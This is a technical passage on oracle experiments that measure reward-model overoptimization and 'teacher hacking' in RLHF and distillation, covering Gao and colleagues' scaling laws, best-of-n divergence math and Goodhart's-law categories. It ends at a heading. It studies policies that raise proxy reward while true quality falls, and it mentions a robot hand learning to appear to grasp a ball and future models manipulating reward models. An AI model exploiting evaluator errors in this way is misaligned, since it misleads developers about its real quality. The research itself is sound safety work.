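# Oracle experiments on proxy objectives in distillation and preference learning

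## Measuring a proxy against an objective that is normally hidden

An oracle experiment is a controlled study of what happens when a language model trains on a stand-in for its real goal. Developers want models that give helpful and correct answers, but they cannot measure those qualities across millions of responses, so they train on a proxy. In preference learning, better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the proxy is a reward model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer. In distillation, it is a teacher, usually a larger model, whose output the new model imitates.

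In an oracle experiment, researchers choose an oracle, which can be a model, program or answer key, and define its output as the truth. They fit a proxy to the oracle, optimize a language model against the proxy, and score the result with both. A developer would normally see only the proxy score. The gold score, which comes from the oracle, shows how the optimization affected performance on the true objective.

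### Why the true objective stays hidden

The direct way to measure what people want is to show them pairs of answers and record their choices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) puts the cost of doing this well at hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars. In its example of a smaller contract, a data vendor charges about $500,000 and delivers labels in weekly batches over about six weeks. The buyer can expect to discard much of the early batches.

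The labels are also noisy. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) flags 125,334 of the 321,600 human comparisons (39%) in HH-RLHF, a widely used dataset from Anthropic, as probably mislabeled. For HelpSteer, a smaller dataset from Nvidia, the estimate is 3.6%. Both estimates deserve some suspicion because nobody has the correct labels to check them against. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) doubt that many of the answers express preferences at all, because people make up an opinion on the spot or read the same question in different ways. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from their data, the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

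Perfectly sincere labels would still have to be numerous. Suppose people prefer model B to model A with probability p, and write δ = p − ½ for the margin. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives the number of judgments that a test at the usual 5% significance level needs in order to detect the difference nine times out of ten:

n ≈ 2.63 / δ²

The constant is (1.96 + 1.28)²/4, from the normal approximation to the binomial. A win rate of 56% requires about 731 judgments, and 52% requires 6,575. The formula describes a best case, since it ignores ties and assumes that the judgments are independent. Small margins are not rare. Lee found a margin of 0.10 or less in 17.6% of the model pairs with at least 200 decisive votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers.

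A study of proxies requires many such comparisons, because it has to track quality over a whole training run and repeat this for proxies of different sizes. Twenty checkpoints for each of ten proxies make 200 comparisons. Detecting a 52% win rate in each would take about 1.3 million judgments in total, four times the size of HH-RLHF. Fitting a smooth curve through the noisy points would reduce that number, but collecting the judgments would still take a research group substantial effort.

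Researchers at Anthropic tried a cheaper check in 2022. They split a preference dataset in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and tracked its score under the other. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gains under the first reward model stopped carrying over to the second at around 150,000 training samples. This check misses errors that the annotators share, because both halves of the data came from the same collection effort and such errors raise both scores. An oracle avoids this problem because its preferences are correct by definition, and scoring with it takes only computing time. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a large reward model as the oracle in place of human judges.

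### Policies, reward models and divergence

The *policy* is the language model being trained, treated as a probability distribution. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x). The model writes a response one token, or word fragment, at a time, and π(y|x) is the product of the probabilities of those tokens.

A *reward model* turns a prompt and a response into a single number, r(x, y). Annotators mostly compare answers and do not grade them, so developers need a rule that connects scores to choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, for instance, trained a family of eight reward models with nothing else:

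P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' choices. The formula depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores from the same reward model.

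*KL divergence* measures how far one distribution P has moved from another, Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y))

The KL divergence is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. In preference learning, P is the current policy and Q is the policy before optimization. Most implementations subtract a multiple of the divergence from the reward to keep the policy from drifting too far from Q. The divergence only roughly measures how much a policy has been optimized. Gao and colleagues point out that a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score, and that a tiny, well-targeted change can greatly alter its behavior.

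The simplest method of optimizing against a reward model trains nothing at all. In *best-of-n* sampling, the policy writes n responses to a prompt, the proxy scores them, and the highest-scoring one becomes the output. Raising n applies more optimization. Its divergence from the original policy has a convenient formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The derivation is short. Let u be the share of the policy's output that a given response beats on the proxy score. For a randomly drawn response, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The largest of n such draws has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and under that density the average of log u is −1/n. So, as in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024),

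∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ log(n·uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n + (n − 1)(−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n

That gives 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000. Past the smallest values of n, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats, so best-of-n applies little optimization relative to the number of samples it uses.

The integral treats u as continuous, which assumes that no single response has a noticeable probability. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound, although many papers used it as if it were exact. It overshoots by at most 2n(n − 1)q, where q is the probability of the most likely response. For a paragraph of prose, q is tiny and the formula is close to exact at moderate n. But if a policy answers yes or no with equal probability, the formula grows without limit as n increases, while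 the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats.

In *distillation*, the student model trains on the teacher's full next-token distribution, which carries more information than the single token the teacher generated. The loss compares the two models' distributions at every position in a text and averages the results. KL divergence is not symmetric, so there are two ways to make the comparison. Forward KL, KL(teacher‖student), penalizes the student for giving little probability to tokens that are likely under the teacher. Reverse KL, KL(student‖teacher), penalizes the student for putting probability on tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

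The order of the two distributions can change the divergence a lot. For best-of-64, the formula above gives a divergence from the original policy of 3.2 nats. Swapping the distributions gives n − 1 − log n, or 58.8 nats, because the original policy regularly produces responses that best-of-64 almost never selects.

The source of the training text also matters. *Offline* data is a fixed set of responses that the student reuses in every epoch (every pass through the data), while *online* data consists of new responses that a model writes during training. When the student writes the responses and the teacher only supplies the target at each token, the method is called *on-policy distillation*, and it typically uses reverse KL. It is used because a student trained only on the teacher's text hasn't been trained to recover from its own mistakes, and in a long answer one odd token tends to lead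 to another.

### The common recipe

Oracle experiments differ in their models and tasks, but nearly all of them follow five steps.

1. Choose the oracle.
2. Let it produce the training data. In preference learning the oracle scores pairs of responses and marks the better one. In distillation it writes responses to a set of prompts.
3. Train the proxy on these data: a reward model on the marked pairs, or a teacher on the written responses.
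4. Optimize a policy against the proxy alone, by best-of-n, reinforcement learning or distillation.
5. Score the policy with both proxy and oracle as the optimization proceeds, and plot the two against each other or against KL divergence.

In distillation, both scores are distances, so lower is better. In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) call the student's distance from the oracle the golden metric and its distance from the teacher the proxy metric.

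In preference learning, researchers tend to make the oracle much larger than the proxy, because a proxy with the same architecture and size might copy the oracle almost perfectly and leave no gap to study. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) argues that the size difference imitates real preference learning, where human preferences are too complex for a network of finite capacity to capture. However, a small network's errors in copying a large one may differ from a network's errors in learning human preferences. The setup also doesn't test the effect of labels that misreport what people want, since the oracle's labels are correct by definition.

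### Four responses

A small invented example shows the whole effect. Suppose a policy can give only four responses to a prompt.

| Response | Base probability | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.38 | 1 | 1 |
| c | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| d | 0.02 | 3 | −3 |

The proxy is right about a, b and c but wrong about d, which it ranks highest and the oracle ranks lowest. Response d might be a fluent and confident fabrication. The proxy would still look like an excellent reward model, because its choices would agree with the oracle's 94% of the time if a developer compared them on pairs of different responses drawn from the policy.

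Now apply best-of-n with n = 4. Each probability follows from the cumulative ones, which are 0.40 for a, 0.78 for "b or lower", 0.98 for "c or lower" and 1 for everything. The winner is "c or lower" only if all four draws are, so that probability is 0.98⁴ = 0.922. Likewise 0.78⁴ = 0.370 and 0.40⁴ = 0.026. Subtracting neighbors gives the chance of each response winning, which is the general method of Beirami and colleagues:

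- a: 0.026
- b: 0.370 − 0.026 = 0.345
- c: 0.922 − 0.370 = 0.552
- d: 1 − 0.922 = 0.078

(The differences come from unrounded values.) The mean proxy score is 0.345·1 + 0.552·2 + 0.078·3 = 1.68, up from 0.84. The mean gold score is 0.345·1 + 0.552·2 − 0.078·3 = 1.22, up from 0.72. The pattern is different for larger n.

| n | Chance of d | Mean proxy score | Mean gold score | Exact KL (nats) | log n − (n − 1)/n |
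|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 1.68 | 1.22 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 0.28 | 2.26 | 0.60 | 1.56 | 1.84 |
| 64 | 0.73 | 2.73 | −1.63 | 2.69 | 3.17 |

The proxy score rises throughout, but the gold score peaks at n = 5 and has fallen below its starting point by n = 15. A developer who stopped at n = 4 would have a better model, while one who continued to n = 64 would have a much worse model with a higher reported score. The proxy's error about d was present from the start but had little effect while d made up 2% of the output. Optimization increased that effect by favoring whatever the proxy rates highest.

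The last two columns show that, with so few distinct responses, the formula's bound exceeds the true divergence at every n above 1. The true divergence cannot exceed log(1/0.02), about 3.9 nats, which it approaches as the probability of d approaches 1.

### Overoptimization and overfitting

*Overoptimization* is optimization that keeps raising the proxy score while the gold score stalls or falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does well on them but badly on new examples of the same task, by the same metric. The usual check for overfitting is to test the model on held-out examples.

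Checking the proxy score on held-out prompts does not catch overoptimization, because the policy has become better at earning proxy reward even on prompts it never saw in training. The same happens with best-of-n, which has no parameters to adjust and so cannot memorize prompts, yet its proxy score also rises with n on new prompts. The link between the proxy score and the gold score does not carry over, and detecting this requires a measurement from outside the proxy.

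Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues note that overfitting can be seen as a case of this law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy and performance on everything else as the goal. Overfitting and over-optimizing a proxy can also make each other worse. A reward model may overfit its preference data, and it is most likely to be wrong about responses it has rarely seen. In the four-response example, d appears in only about 4 of every 100 pairs that the original policy writes, so a proxy has little chance to learn that d is bad. In distillation, the proxy is the teacher, and a student can copy its errors as faithfully as its strengths. Tiapkin and colleagues use the term *teacher hacking* for cases where a student moves closer to the teacher while moving away from the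 oracle.

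## A large reward model in place of human judges

Later oracle experiments in preference learning mostly copy a design that Gao and colleagues published at OpenAI in 2022, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for human judges. Gao's team found that two short formulas describe how the score from the gold model rises and then falls during optimization. Their models all come from the GPT-3 family of 2020, and the largest has 6 billion parameters, so the fitted numbers are out of date, but the design is still in use. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) reused it in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies from the much newer Qwen3 family.

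### The setup

Gao and colleagues took their prompts from InstructGPT, an instruction-following model that OpenAI had trained on human preferences earlier the same year. They used InstructGPT's 6B reward model (B for billion parameters, M for million) as their oracle, the gold reward model. The policy, a 1.2B GPT-3 model already trained for two epochs on answers written by people, wrote 100,000 pairs of answers for the gold model to label. They held out 10,000 pairs for testing and trained proxies ranging from 3M to 3B parameters on the rest. They dropped two even smaller proxies that did little better than chance.

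The labels are deterministic, so the answer with the higher gold score always counts as preferred, whether it leads by 0.1 points or by 3. Gao and colleagues tried sampling the labels instead, but got noisier results.

Training on labels that carry no uncertainty makes a proxy overconfident, so its scores spread too widely. To correct this, the researchers multiplied each proxy's scores by a constant, chosen so that its predicted probabilities matched the gold model's as closely as possible. They also shifted every reward model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one. A gold score of 0.5 therefore means half a standard deviation better than the initial policy's average answer. They made all these adjustments after the experiments. Best-of-n results are unaffected, because the adjustments preserve the order of the scores. Reinforcement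 learning results are probably unaffected too, because the training algorithm (Adam) is insensitive to the scale of the loss.

They optimized the policy with either best-of-n sampling or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how far each update can move the policy from a recent version of itself. In nearly all the PPO runs, they set the usual penalty on KL divergence from the initial policy to zero.

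Measuring best-of-n directly would be wasteful, since averaging over 100 groups of 1,000 responses takes 100,000 responses per prompt. Gao and colleagues instead used an estimator that gets every value of n from a single pool. Draw N responses and sort them by proxy score, from lowest to highest. If every subset of n responses is equally likely, the response in position i wins whenever the other n − 1 members come from the i − 1 responses below it. With gᵢ for its gold score and C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b items from a, the expected gold score is

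Σ gᵢ · C(i − 1, n − 1) / C(N, n), summed from i = n to N

One example of the text being scored is a riddle from the prompt set, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy in this case had 12M parameters.

| n | Highest-scoring answer under the proxy | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A ramble about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 3 | A pipe that has trouble staying full | 0.03 | −0.02 |
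| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

By n = 10 the policy has found the right answer, and further search replaces it with wrong answers that the proxy scores higher. The gold score for a single question fluctuates, and the curve is smooth only when averaged over many questions.

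### Two laws for the gold score

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one, and R the average gold score, which starts at zero. The laws that Gao and colleagues fitted are

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the best-of-n law, α is the initial rate at which the gold score rises, and β sets how quickly the rise slows and reverses. They play similar roles in the other law, where the logarithm makes the reversal much more gradual.

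Gao and colleagues used the square root because earlier work had treated KL divergence as a squared distance. Aouad and colleagues give a deeper reason. Suppose the gold scores of the initial policy's responses follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For any two distributions P and Q and any function f, a standard inequality holds:

average of f under P ≤ KL(P‖Q) + log(average of eᶠ under Q)

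Let Q be the initial policy, P the optimized one, K the divergence between them, and f = t(r − μ), where r is the gold score and t any positive number. For a normal distribution the last term equals t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

gain in gold score ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). With σ = 1, the gold score therefore cannot exceed about 1.41d, even if the proxy is perfect. The best possible result is a straight line when plotted against d, and an imperfect proxy produces a curve below it.

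The law for reinforcement learning exceeds this ceiling close to d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Gao and colleagues say that it probably doesn't hold there. They tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but this predicted later parts of the curve substantially worse. They also tried a power law, d(α − βdᵞ), but it needs a third coefficient, and the best fits had small values of γ, which bring it close to the logarithmic form. The logarithmic form has also been useful for methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits it to these methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 in place of gold scores.

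### Where the gold score peaks

Both laws give the best stopping point in closed form. For best-of-n, R = αd − βd² has the slope α − 2βd, which is zero at

d = α/2β, where R = α²/4β

(A chart caption in the paper has α/2β as the peak gold score, but this is the position of the peak and not its height.) For reinforcement learning, R = αd − βd log d has the slope α − β − β log d. Setting this to zero gives log d = α/β − 1, so the peak lies at

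d = exp(α/β − 1)

At that point α − β log d = β, and the peak score is simply R = βd.

Some invented coefficients show how the peaks behave.

| Method | α | β | d at peak | KL at peak (nats) | Peak gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.20 | 2.00 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| Best-of-n | 0.8 | 0.16 | 2.50 | 6.3 | 1.00 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.20 | 4.48 | 20.1 | 0.90 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.5 | 0.16 | 8.37 | 70.1 | 1.34 |

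In the best-of-n rows, cutting β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter, but the n needed to reach it rises from about 150 to about 1,400. Reinforcement learning is even more sensitive to β, because the peak's position depends on it exponentially.

The laws also give how far a developer can optimize past the peak before the policy is no better than at the start. For best-of-n, the gold score R returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the peak distance and four times the peak KL. In the first row that is 16 nats, or about 24 million samples per prompt, so few people would reach it by accident. Under the reinforcement learning law, R returns to zero at e times the peak distance, or about 7.4 times the peak KL, which a developer can reach just by training for longer.

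### A prediction made in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law when they had results only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, and the law predicted the new gold scores well. This is a harder test than fitting existing data, because a formula with two free coefficients can fit many hump-shaped curves, especially if researchers choose it after looking at all the data.

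Extrapolating to sixty times as many samples is a modest step for the law, because it increases the distance d by only 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The result is good evidence that the curve keeps bending as the law predicts over modest increases in distance, but weaker evidence about much larger distances. The evidence for the reinforcement learning law is weaker. Gao and colleagues fitted its coefficients to the early part of each run and compared the extrapolation with the rest, but they had already seen the later data when they chose the formula.

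The proxy score was harder to predict than the gold score. It looks nearly linear in d, but a linear fit extrapolated badly, and fits of the same form as the gold laws underestimated it at large KL. A developer who can see only the proxy score therefore has no reliable formula for predicting it.

### Proxy size, data and policy size

Larger reward models were better proxies. With the policy fixed at 1.2B parameters and the training set at 90,000 comparisons, both best-of-n coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted all the proxies, while β fell as they grew. The peak score is β·exp(α/β − 1), so a lower β raises the peak whenever α is greater than β. These trends are regular enough that researchers can estimate a proxy's peak before optimizing against it.

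Increasing the proxy's size can still help when the proxy is already larger than the policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their proxies were language models that pick the better of two stories, and their oracle was a 32B model of the same kind. For a 4B policy, the 14B proxy gave the best results among proxies that answered without reasoning first. Among those that reasoned first, the 8B proxy did slightly better than the 14B one.

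With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely improved on guessing, and optimizing against them brought almost no gain in gold score. More passes through the same data did not help, as the table shows for four passes. The losses in the table are averages over proxies of several sizes, and random guessing gives a validation loss of 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2).

| Training data | Validation loss |
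|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.686 |
| 2,000 comparisons, four passes | 0.684 |
| 8,000 comparisons, one pass | 0.655 |

The second and third rows use the same number of training examples, so the difference comes from the new comparisons. Above the threshold, every proxy improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Surprisingly, larger proxies didn't need substantially less data to pass the threshold. Gao and colleagues warn that this contradicts other results inside OpenAI and may be an artifact of their setup. They also found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of data, though Aouad and colleagues later tried to find one.

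Gao and colleagues suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimization, regardless of their size and how much data they were trained on, but they describe the evidence as weak. This relationship would be useful because developers can measure validation loss without an oracle.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected. A 6B policy started with a higher gold score than a 1.2B one and gained less from optimization, which makes sense because it had less to learn from the same proxy. Both policies reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same, even though one might expect a more capable policy to find the proxy's errors sooner. The results were similar with a 12M and a 3B proxy, but two policy sizes are too few to establish a trend.

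Raychev and colleagues found a different pattern with judges that reason before giving a verdict. The gold rating of an 8B policy peaked around training step 130 and that of a 4B policy around step 320, while two smaller policies were still near their best at the end of the run, around step 460. This makes it risky to assume that policy size is irrelevant, although it doesn't directly contradict the 2022 result, which compares policies by KL rather than by training steps.

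### The KL penalty and the two optimizers

Gao and colleagues tested the usual KL penalty by repeating the PPO runs with penalties of different strengths, using a policy and a proxy of 1.2B parameters each. A penalized policy followed the same curve of gold score against KL as an unpenalized one, but stopped earlier along it. A developer could have got the same gold score by dropping the penalty and ending the run sooner.

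At a given KL, runs with a KL penalty earned more proxy reward with no measurable increase in gold reward, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. For this reason, the other runs have no penalty. The researchers caution that the result may be particularly sensitive to the training settings, most of which they left at their defaults. PPO also has a built-in penalty on movement away from a recent policy rather than the initial one. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

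If a penalty works like early stopping, a strong one can stop a policy long before its peak. Results from Raychev and colleagues fit this reading. They varied the strength of a comparable restraint over a fifty-fold range. The weakest setting gave the highest gold rating, 1,122 points on the Elo scale (a rating system borrowed from chess), while the strongest gave 357. In their smoothed records, the strongly restrained policy had moved only about 0.06 nats at its best, and the weakly restrained one about 0.9.

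KL is a useful measure of optimization only within a single method. Best-of-n picks from the initial policy's own responses, and its KL grows roughly with log n. In PPO, each update builds on the previous one, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. PPO took far more KL than best-of-n both to reach its peak score and to decline from it. In the invented table, likewise, one best-of-n policy peaks at 4 nats, while a PPO policy with a similar peak score takes 20. If a developer applied a safe KL limit from best-of-n to PPO, training would end much too early.

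PPO and best-of-n look far more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy score. PPO at first needs a larger increase in proxy score to reach the same gold score as best-of-n, but its gold score then peaks higher. A reader on the forum LessWrong asked Gao and colleagues why they had chosen KL, and they answered that they mostly used it because earlier work did.

### Noise and other causes of the fall

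A fitted curve doesn't explain why the gold score falls, so Gao and colleagues turned to *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018), which describes four ways that optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Selecting the highest values of an imperfect measure also selects for errors that inflate it, so the goal's true value is lower than the measured one. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure.

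In *extremal* Goodhart, optimization moves into a region where the earlier relationship between the proxy and the true objective no longer holds. Gao and colleagues give the example of answer length. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a proxy may learn to prefer longer answers without limit, which is wrong past some length.

*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone raises the measure without advancing the goal, such as when a teacher changes grades. Answer length can fail this way too. Informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer doesn't make it more informative.

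*Adversarial* Goodhart requires another agent with its own aims. The standard story, which may not be true, is that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The noise case has an exact formula. Let the gold score X be normally distributed, and let the proxy score be X + Z, where Z is normally distributed noise independent of X. Measure X and Z from their averages, so that each has mean zero, and write v for the variance of X and w for the variance of Z. Among responses with proxy score c, the average gold score is then

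c · v / (v + w)

This is the ordinary regression line for two normal variables. Its slope is the covariance of X with X + Z, which is v, divided by the variance of X + Z, which is v + w. If v = 1 and w = 0.25, the slope is 0.8, and responses with a proxy score of 3 have an average gold score of 2.4. The proxy overestimates the gold score of these responses, but the slope is positive however large the noise is. A higher proxy score therefore always means a higher average gold score, so noise of this kind cannot produce the fall that Gao and colleagues observed. The proof also covers noise that isn't normal, provided it stays within narrow bounds.

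Other kinds of noise can have worse effects. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, extended the analysis to heavy-tailed noise, in which extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution. When the noise is independent of the gold score and its tails are light enough, stronger selection can raise the gold score without limit, provided the gold score itself has no upper limit. With sufficiently heavy tails, almost all extreme proxy scores are due to noise, and the average gold score returns to its starting level as selection gets stronger. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise conclude that whether over-optimization is useless or harmful depends on the tails of the gap between measure and goal.

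But independent noise cannot push the average gold score below its starting value, however heavy the noise's tails are. Suppose a rule accepts every response whose proxy score exceeds a threshold. For any fixed amount of noise, the accepted responses are those whose gold score exceeds some level, so their average gold score is at least the average over all responses. Any rule that favors responses solely for having higher proxy scores, including best-of-n, is equivalent to a mixture of such threshold rules. Both fitted laws drop below zero at large enough d. A decline that deep requires errors tied to particular kinds of response, like the proxy's overly high score for response d in the four-response example.

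Kwa and colleagues didn't see signs of heavy tails in their scores either. They used Starling, a 7B reward model, to score 16,000 texts from Llama 7B-chat, and the scores were approximately normal. They also found no evidence of heavy tails in a smaller reward model, though they think the errors of real reward models are probably not independent of quality.

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference between the slope of the proxy score and α to regressional Goodhart, which looks much the same as causal Goodhart in their data. They expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of β and for the fall in the gold score. On this reading, β is smaller for larger proxy reward models because they stay accurate further from their training data.

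There is little evidence for this division. No experiment in the paper manipulates noise and distribution shift separately. The proxy score isn't linear enough to have a single slope, and α varied with proxy size under best-of-n but not under reinforcement learning, although both methods used the same proxies. A commenter on LessWrong doubted that Goodhart effects separate so neatly. In reply, Gao and colleagues defended only the part of regressional Goodhart that satisfies the assumptions of their proof, and agreed that the rest is "a bit blurry".

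### The predicted gain from repeated rounds

If the gold score falls because the policy leaves the region where the proxy is accurate, new labels from the region it has moved into should help. In repeated rounds of RLHF, developers optimize for a while, collect preferences on the policy's current responses, train a new reward model and continue. Gao and colleagues used their law to predict how much this would help, but did not run the experiment.

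Split a total distance d into k rounds of d/k each, and assume that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The second assumption has some support, since KL grew with the square of the number of steps, which makes d proportional to the steps. Each round then adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and k rounds together give

R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Relabeling therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. It doesn't change the α term, so it doesn't reduce any loss from ordinary noise. With the invented coefficients α = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the gold score for a single round peaks at 0.90 when d = 4.48. Dividing the same distance into four rounds adds 0.2 × 4.48 × log 4 = 1.24, for a total of 2.14.

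The best stopping point also moves. Repeating the earlier derivation with the extra term gives a peak at k times the original distance and k times the original height. The formula can't hold indefinitely, because it predicts that the gold score grows without limit as the number of rounds increases. It fails once the rounds are short enough to fall in the region near d = 0 where the law itself is wrong, and Gao and colleagues didn't know where that region ends. Later experiments have tested repeated rounds directly.

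### What the design leaves out

Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their setup is that it leaves out any gap between labels and human intent. In real preference learning, annotators sometimes choose an answer that only appears to be what they want. They cite an earlier robotics experiment in which people judged whether a robot hand had grasped a ball, and the hand learned to look as if it had. The riddle is a milder case, because the gold model gave the wrong answer, the pothole, 0.55 and the correct answer, the sponge, 0.48. The experiment therefore counted the change from the correct answer to the wrong one as an improvement.

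The proxies and the gold model also share an architecture and may make the same mistakes. If both overrate confident prose, for example, a policy can exploit that weakness while both scores go up. In the version published in 2023, Gao and colleagues added that their method can therefore give only a lower bound on overoptimization, and that the underestimate probably gets worse as the proxy approaches the size of the gold model. The largest proxy had half as many parameters as the gold model, so some of its apparent robustness may come from resembling the gold model rather than from predicting human preferences better.

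The paper covers only one set of prompts in detail, although the researchers mention visually similar curves in WebGPT, a project on answering questions using a web browser. Gao and colleagues also did not expect their experiments to capture adversarial Goodhart, because they judged the models too weak for it. A GPT-3 policy drifts toward high proxy scores because training rewards them, without any strategy for manipulating the reward model. The researchers thought more capable systems might one day use such strategies, and that the change could be abrupt and break the trends they had measured, so they advised caution in extrapolating the laws.

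## How much optimization a given amount of preference data supports

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the number of comparisons used to train a proxy, although anyone who buys preference data has to decide how much to collect and how hard to optimize against the result. Aouad and colleagues proposed such a law in September 2026. With M comparisons and a limit of K nats on the divergence from the initial policy, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

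√min(log M, K)

The smaller of K and log M sets the limit. Once K is well above log M, further optimization stops helping, and if the policy is confined to a small K, more data doesn't help. Even when the amount of data is the limit, additional comparisons help very little because of the logarithm and the square root.

### A model of choosing among responses

The law comes from a simplified model with a large, fixed collection of possible responses. Their gold scores are independent and normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Each response has the same probability p of being an admissible answer to a given prompt. Annotators compare M pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of the gold scores or of which responses will be admissible for later prompts.

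The base policy chooses responses independently of the gold scores, so their average gold score is μ. The optimized policy has access to the annotators' labels and the admissible responses before it chooses. Its gain is the amount by which its average gold score exceeds μ.

The share p represents generalization. When p = 1, every comparison is relevant to every prompt, while when p = 0.001, only about one in a thousand of the labeled responses is relevant to a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues treat p as a stylized quantity and do not estimate it.

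They prove that no policy in this model can gain more than

σ√(2 min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

The part that depends on K is the σ√(2K) ceiling derived earlier for best-of-n and reinforcement learning. It applies here because the base policy's choices don't depend on the gold scores, so the gold scores of those choices are still normally distributed.

The data half takes a few more steps.

1. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses.
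2. The labels carry no information about any other response, so its expected gold score is still μ and choosing it gains nothing.
3. The gain therefore cannot exceed the average of Z, the lead over μ of the best admissible response in the dataset. If none of them beats μ, Z is zero.
4. For any positive t, eᵗᶻ (with z = Z) is at most 1 plus the sum of exp(t(R − μ)) over the admissible responses in the dataset, where R is a response's gold score. On average there are at most 2pM such responses, and each term averages exp(t²σ²/2). The average of eᵗᶻ is therefore at most (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).
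5. By Jensen's inequality, t times the average of Z is at most the logarithm of the average of eᵗᶻ. Dividing by t gives

average of Z ≤ log(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

This is the same expression that was minimized to derive the σ√(2K) ceiling, with log(1 + 2pM) in place of K, so its minimum is σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). Both ceilings hold, so the lower one is the limit.

The table shows the largest useful KL, log(1 + 2pM), and the corresponding ceiling on the gain.

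| Comparisons | KL limit, p = 1 (nats) | Ceiling, p = 1 | KL limit, p = 0.001 (nats) | Ceiling, p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.1 | 3.77σ | 0.8 | 1.26σ |
| 30,000 | 11.0 | 4.69σ | 4.1 | 2.87σ |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.16σ | 6.4 | 3.58σ |
| 600,000 | 14.0 | 5.29σ | 7.1 | 3.77σ |

Doubling M from 300,000 to 600,000 comparisons raises the KL limit by about 0.69 nats (log 2). This raises the ceiling on the gain by 2.6% for p = 1 and 5.3% for p = 0.001. Doubling the ceiling at p = 0.001 would take about 65 trillion comparisons.

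The stopping point the law gives depends heavily on the unknown p. With 300,000 comparisons, best-of-n reaches the KL limit at n ≈ 1,600 if p is 0.001 and at n ≈ 1.6 million if p is 1.

### How close a policy can get

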